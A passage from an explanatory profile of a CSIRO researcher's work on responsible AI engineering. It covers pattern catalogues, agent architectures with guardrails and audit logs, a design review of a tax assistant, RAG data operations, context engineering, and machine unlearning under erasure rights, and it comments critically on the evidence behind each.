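Next, staff who know the subject write the answers, along with sample questions to train the chatbot to recognise what customers are asking. Real questions from call-centre logs would be better, but they are hard to get, so staff have to guess how customers would phrase their questions. If the staff all have similar backgrounds, the chatbot may do badly with customers who phrase things differently. Lu and colleagues recommend using a diverse team for this step and checking any real logs for bias and private information.

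Watson Assistant can also suggest changes to its own configuration. Under the mode switcher pattern, these take effect only if a developer approves them. The team first releases the chatbot to a small group of customers, stores the conversations and has experts or auditors review them. The case study added blind testing and *k*-fold cross-validation to the catalogue of patterns. The second is a standard machine learning method that splits the data into *k* parts and tests on each in turn, so its earlier absence from the catalogue suggests that the literature search had gaps.

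### Whether the patterns reduce harm

Lu and colleagues wrote at the end of the catalogue that they still planned to validate its effectiveness in industrial projects. They presented the chatbot study as demonstrating the catalogue's usefulness, and it does show that people who know the catalogue can find a pattern for each risk in a realistic process. But four of the study's six authors had helped to write the catalogue. The researchers also didn't compare the chatbot with one built without the patterns, or count biased answers or complaints before and after applying them.

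The known uses don't establish whether the patterns work either. For the diverse-team pattern, the catalogue cites Google's annual diversity report and similar material from Microsoft and Meta. This is evidence that the companies say they want diverse teams, but not that their AI is less biased as a result. For the mode switcher, it cites Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers can override, but that doesn't show that they do so in time.

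The doubt is more serious for some patterns than for others. If a company releases a faulty chatbot to 5% of its customers and catches the fault, the other 95% never encounter it, so the benefit is clear without a trial. Ethics training and codes of ethics, however, help only if they change what people do. According to the catalogue, a code of ethics relies on individuals to do the right thing, with limited monitoring and enforcement.

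These softer measures are also among the easiest to adopt, so a company could adopt several and change little about its product. In an opinion article for the Australian think tank CEDA, Zhu and his co-authors wrote that responsible AI is "neither a box-ticking exercise nor a one-off initiative". The catalogue makes box-ticking harder by listing drawbacks, but it doesn't rank its patterns by how well they work. On its *RAI Pattern Catalogue* page, CSIRO promises "something for everyone working in AI", but that is little help to a small team with time for only five of the 55 patterns. A better test would be to have comparable teams build the same product, half of them using the catalogue, and have outsiders count the faults.

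Lu and colleagues opened the chatbot study with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months before the study appeared, but the chatbot they analysed gives answers that people have written. Experts can review every one of those answers before a customer sees it, which they can't do with a language model that composes a new answer each time.

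## What has she worked on since language models spread, and what has she said about AI risk?

Systems built on a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, such as a language model) need checks that run while they are in use. AI agents, which use such a model to plan and take steps towards a goal, also need checks on their actions. Since 2023, much of Xu's work has dealt with the software around the model, including what the model reads, what it may do and what record it leaves.

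### One request through an agent

*Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 57 studies of agents and combines the recurring parts into a reference architecture, a template that designers can adapt for particular systems. Xu is the third of six authors.

If an office manager types a request to book three people a two-day trip to Brisbane for under $3,000, a "passive goal creator" works out the goal from the text. A "proactive" one would also monitor the manager's screen, clicks or gestures, which gives it more context but collects far more personal data. A prompt generator then puts the goal and the budget into a template. Before the prompt reaches the model, an input guardrail checks it and can remove private details such as a passport number.

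The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. GPT-4's was about 300 pages at the time. The context window serves as short-term memory and holds the current task, while older material, such as the staff's usual hotel, stays in long-term memory until the agent fetches it. The model then writes a plan to find flights, find a hotel, check the total and book. It can also consider several options at each step, but this takes more calls to the model. The same model, another model or the manager can criticise the plan before the agent carries it out.

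Next, a task executor carries out the steps, using tools such as an airline's booking service. Execution guardrails compare each action with lists of what the agent may and may not do. Other guardrails check retrieved documents, intermediate steps and the final reply.

A "black box recorder" stores the inputs and outputs of every component, including the guardrails, with the time and place. Lu and colleagues suggest keeping this log on a blockchain. If the staff's hotel booking turns out to be for the wrong month, the log can show whether the manager, the model or the booking tool introduced the mistake. That matters because the agent's owner, the model's supplier and the tool's supplier may all share responsibility. But the recorder also keeps a second copy of all the private information that passes through the agent.

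Lu and colleagues tested the template by matching its parts to those of two early agents, MetaGPT and HuggingGPT. This shows that the template can describe agents other people have built, but the researchers didn't build agents with and without it to see which behaved better.

### Eighteen patterns for agents

*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes 18 patterns drawn from the same review, in the format Xu had used for blockchain. She is the sixth of eight authors.

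In "human reflection", the agent shows its plan and reasoning to the user or an expert, who comments until satisfied. The office manager might notice a 6 a.m. flight that nobody wants. People can object before the agent acts, but each round takes time and money, their comments may be vague, and a reviewer with a skewed view of the facts can make the plan worse.

In "voting-based cooperation", one agent drafts an answer and others vote on how to improve it, much as several oracles can vote on a rainfall figure. The votes leave a record of which agent supported what. The drawbacks are extra communication and the chance that a few agents gain most of the voting power. In one of the catalogue's examples, agents based on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted on 24 urban projects and tended to make uniform choices, while human voters differed. This suggests another problem, since adding more agents gives little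 protection if they all share the same blind spots.

*Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) offers a catalogue built on system theory. It classes the Data61 patterns as specific architectural choices and criticizes most work in the area for lacking a unifying theory. That is a fair description of patterns collected from the literature, but it probably matters more to someone building an agent that nobody has measured how much each pattern helps.

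### Reviewing the design of a tax assistant

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) to agents, whose behaviour can change after release as they gain new memories and tools. Architects have long used ATAM to judge designs. The people involved write scenarios, and analysts work out how the system would respond. Xu is the sixth of the paper's nine authors, who include Rick Kazman, a co-author of ATAM.

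The reviewers establish the agent's goals, read the rules that apply to it, turn both into requirements and examine the existing design. They then write scenarios, rank them, analyse how the design handles each one and recommend improvements. After release, they watch for new risks and revise the scenarios, which restarts the analysis. The method gives them a general scenario for each of 11 quality attributes, including privacy, safety and contestability.

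The case study was Luna, an assistant that answers tax professionals' questions using the Australian Taxation Office's legal database. Two of the authors work for Empathetic AI, the company behind it. The team chose seven of the 11 attributes, leaving out security, fairness, availability and safety. In one scenario, a professional disputes Luna's advice on retirement contributions. Luna must log the objection and pass it to tax experts, who must resolve every such case within 48 hours.

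The review found that the design had no support for learning from feedback, reusing earlier answers or monitoring the whole system. The team added a memory and a logging layer, and extended the privacy checks from the user's prompt to every component because sensitive data could appear elsewhere. It rejected some improvements, such as sending several versions of each question to the model, because they cost too much.

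Cost also limited Luna's accuracy. Luna was supposed to use the latest law, but the team collected new tax rulings weekly instead of daily, so it could miss a ruling for several days. The figures in the scenarios, such as 95% accuracy, are targets, and Lu and colleagues reported no measurements against them. Their study is good evidence that a structured review finds gaps in a design, but it doesn't show that the revised Luna gave better advice.

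### Keeping retrieved information up to date

Luna uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Luna's late rulings are an example of the problem that *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) sets out to manage. Xu is the first author, and her co-authors include Weber, Lu and Zhu.

A typical RAG system splits documents into chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the question into an embedding, then looks for chunks with similar embeddings. A common measure is cosine similarity, cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which equals 1 when the embeddings of the question *q* and the chunk *d* point in the same direction. A reranker sorts the best matches, and the system adds them to the prompt.

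The owner can update such a system without retraining the model, but its documents may change every hour while its software changes every few months. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the data a lifecycle separate from the usual cycle of building, testing and releasing software.

When a new tax ruling replaces an old one, for instance, a crawler fetches the new ruling and extracts the text. The system checks that the text is complete and current, and looks for duplicates and contradictions. It saves the new version in a central store and archives the old one in case somebody needs it. Then it creates embeddings for the changed chunks and updates the search index. If this last step fails, the assistant can keep quoting the old ruling even though the central store is correct.

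Xu and colleagues recommend testing single modules, then whole components such as retrieval, then the complete system. One retrieval measure is recall@*K*, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first *K* results. If four rulings are relevant to a question and three are in the top ten, recall@10 is 0.75. The model may still give a wrong answer based on those rulings, so testers also have to check the final answers.

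The tests can also go out of date. If users start asking about cryptocurrency but the test questions cover only rental property, good scores mean little. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of questions automatically and adding tests when, for example, fewer than 85% of real questions closely resemble a test question.

*RAGOps* is most useful as a checklist of what can become outdated. A live outside source is fresher than a stored copy, but there is rarely time to verify it before answering. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot detect false material planted by an attacker, which is a serious gap for agents because they may act on what they retrieve. The evidence comes from two projects, a tax assistant that appears to be Luna and a tool for scientists, and includes no before-and-after figures.

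### Asking a person during retrieval

Xu is first author of *Agentic RAG with Human-in-the-Retrieval*, a five-page paper at ICSA in 2025. It describes a system that can consult an expert the way it consults a database, since some knowledge isn't in any document. *RAGOps* develops the same idea.

For example, the scientists' tool, Magda Copilot, helps find enzymes that break down PET plastic. It starts from an enzyme known to work, searches for proteins with similar sequences, looks up their biochemical properties in an internal table and examines their structures. Researchers then test the candidates in the laboratory. The table may not include an explanation of what a column means or why some values look odd, but a biologist who knows the experiments can supply one, which the system adds to the model's prompt.

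Under the human reflection pattern, a person reviews a plan the agent has already made, but here the person supplies a missing fact before the model builds on a wrong guess. Constant questions would make the tool useless, so Xu and colleagues want it to ask only when the information is critical, the case is unusual, the top results are nearly tied or the AI is very uncertain. They call this a major challenge, and the last condition looks the hardest to meet, because a system that is wrong but confident would not trigger it.

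The designers must also decide what to do with the answer. Adding it to the shared data helps the next user, but an unpublished idea may have to stay in a separate store. An expert can be mistaken too, and a mistake in the shared data reaches every user. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend recording what each person contributed and monitoring its effect.

### Treating context as files

Xu's work then widened from retrieved documents to everything a model reads, including instructions, memories, descriptions of tools and people's notes. Choosing and maintaining this material is called context engineering. In *Everything is Context*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) borrowed the Unix operating system's principle that "everything is a file". Their design puts all these sources into one tree of folders, where an agent can use the same few commands on each, such as list, read, write and search.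 The agent can find a tool when it needs one, so the prompt doesn't have to describe every tool in advance.

The design keeps a permanent history of all interactions, an editable memory made from that history and a scratchpad for temporary work. When a question arrives, a "constructor" selects material that fits the context window and that the agent has permission to see. It writes a manifest of what it included, what it left out and why. An "updater" replaces outdated material during the conversation. An "evaluator" checks the answer against its sources, saves verified facts to memory and calls in a person if confidence is low or the facts conflict.

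The manifest is probably the most practical part. If an assistant gives bad tax advice, a developer can use the manifest to check whether the right ruling was missing, left out of the prompt, or included in it. If the ruling was included, the manifest can't show why the model didn't use it.

Xu worked on the design with three people from the software company ArcBlock, Quan Bai of the University of Tasmania, and Zhu. They built it into AIGNE, an open-source framework for agents, and demonstrated a chatbot that remembers conversations and an assistant for the code-hosting site GitHub. The two demonstrations show that the file interface works, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare their agents with others on accuracy, cost or the time needed to trace a fault. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) cites AIGNE as one of several signs that developers are converging on files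 and code as a common interface, so the approach has support beyond her team.

### When somebody asks to be forgotten

These designs keep a great deal of data. *RAGOps* favours archiving old versions over deleting them, and the example policy in *Everything is Context* allows the system to compress its history but never delete it. This helps auditors but is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure, which Xu had already studied in two papers. Under European data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, normally within a month.

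*Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023), which lists Xu last of seven authors, compares language models with search engines. After a European court ruled against Google in 2014, the company processed more than 3.2 million removal requests in five years. A search engine can drop a result from its index, but a language model has no equivalent entry because training spreads what it learns across billions of parameters. The model may still repeat somebody's personal data or generate false details about them.

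Zhang and colleagues argued that organisations that train language models should count as data controllers, which makes them legally responsible, even if they call a commercial chatbot a research preview. The remedies they considered include machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, and guardrails that block certain outputs. Guardrails are quick to add, but they leave the data in the model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) described fast unlearning methods as still far from ready for use.

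Unlearning can also affect fairness. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), on which Xu is the sixth of nine authors, compares full retraining with two faster methods. The first, SISA, splits the training data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. With five equal shards, removing one person's data means retraining on at most a fifth of the data. The second, AmnesiacML, records how each batch of training data changed the parameters and subtracts the changes from any batch that included the person's data. It can't guarantee that all of that data's influence is gone.

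The researchers tested the methods on data about income, bank customers and criminal reoffending. One of their four fairness measures was disparate impact:

DI = P(favourable prediction | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable prediction | advantaged group)

If a model predicts a high income for 10% of women and 25% of men, its DI is 0.4, and equal rates would give 1. Randomly deleting 1% to 20% of the data had no clear effect on fairness. When the team then deleted half the data from one group, SISA came closest to a DI of 1 in nine of ten cases, provided that the people likely to request deletion were in the same shards.

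A company would have to predict who those people are. Even before any deletions, SISA also reduced accuracy by less than 10% on the two larger datasets. The models were small networks trained on tables, so the results may not carry over to language models. But they suggest that engineers should check fairness when they choose a deletion method. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) later showed that most efficient unlearning methods can't accommodate popular techniques for making models fairer, and proposed one that can.

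RAG avoids part of the problem if personal data is stored in documents and not used to train the model. The operator can then delete a document, but also has to find its copies in archives, logs and summaries. The file system in *Everything is Context* could help, because each memory keeps a reference to its source. The file system's permanent history would still need an exception for erasure requests.

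### Public statements on AI

According to her CSIRO profile, Xu speaks publicly about the responsible use of AI in education. She works with education departments, schools and companies, and encourages school students, particularly young women, to take up AI and software engineering. The profile gives no details of her advice to schools. It describes her research aim as AI systems that are "trustworthy, scalable, and human-centered".

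Her fullest discussion of regulation as first author is a short part of *RAGOps*. She and her co-authors wrote that RAG systems must follow data protection law, the EU AI Act and safety standards, and that software can automate some of the compliance work, such as producing the information that transparency rules require. Automation is realistic for records of what a system retrieved and answered, but harder for fairness, because somebody must first decide which differences between people are acceptable.

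*RAGOps* deals with the dangers of a particular product, such as false or toxic answers, leaked data and malicious database queries. *Everything is Context* gives people a continuing role in checking and correcting AI. Neither paper discusses catastrophic risk or humans losing control of advanced AI. Papers on retrieval and file systems would seldom do so, so the omission isn't evidence of what Xu thinks about these risks.

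Lu and Zhu have written about AI safety more directly. In 2024, they and two colleagues, not including Xu, published a taxonomy of guardrails for agents. It uses the "Swiss cheese model", in which every layer of protection has holes, so designers stack several layers so that one catches what another misses. Lu also led the Luna review, which drew its requirements partly from Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Xu contributed to that review and cites the taxonomy in *RAGOps*.
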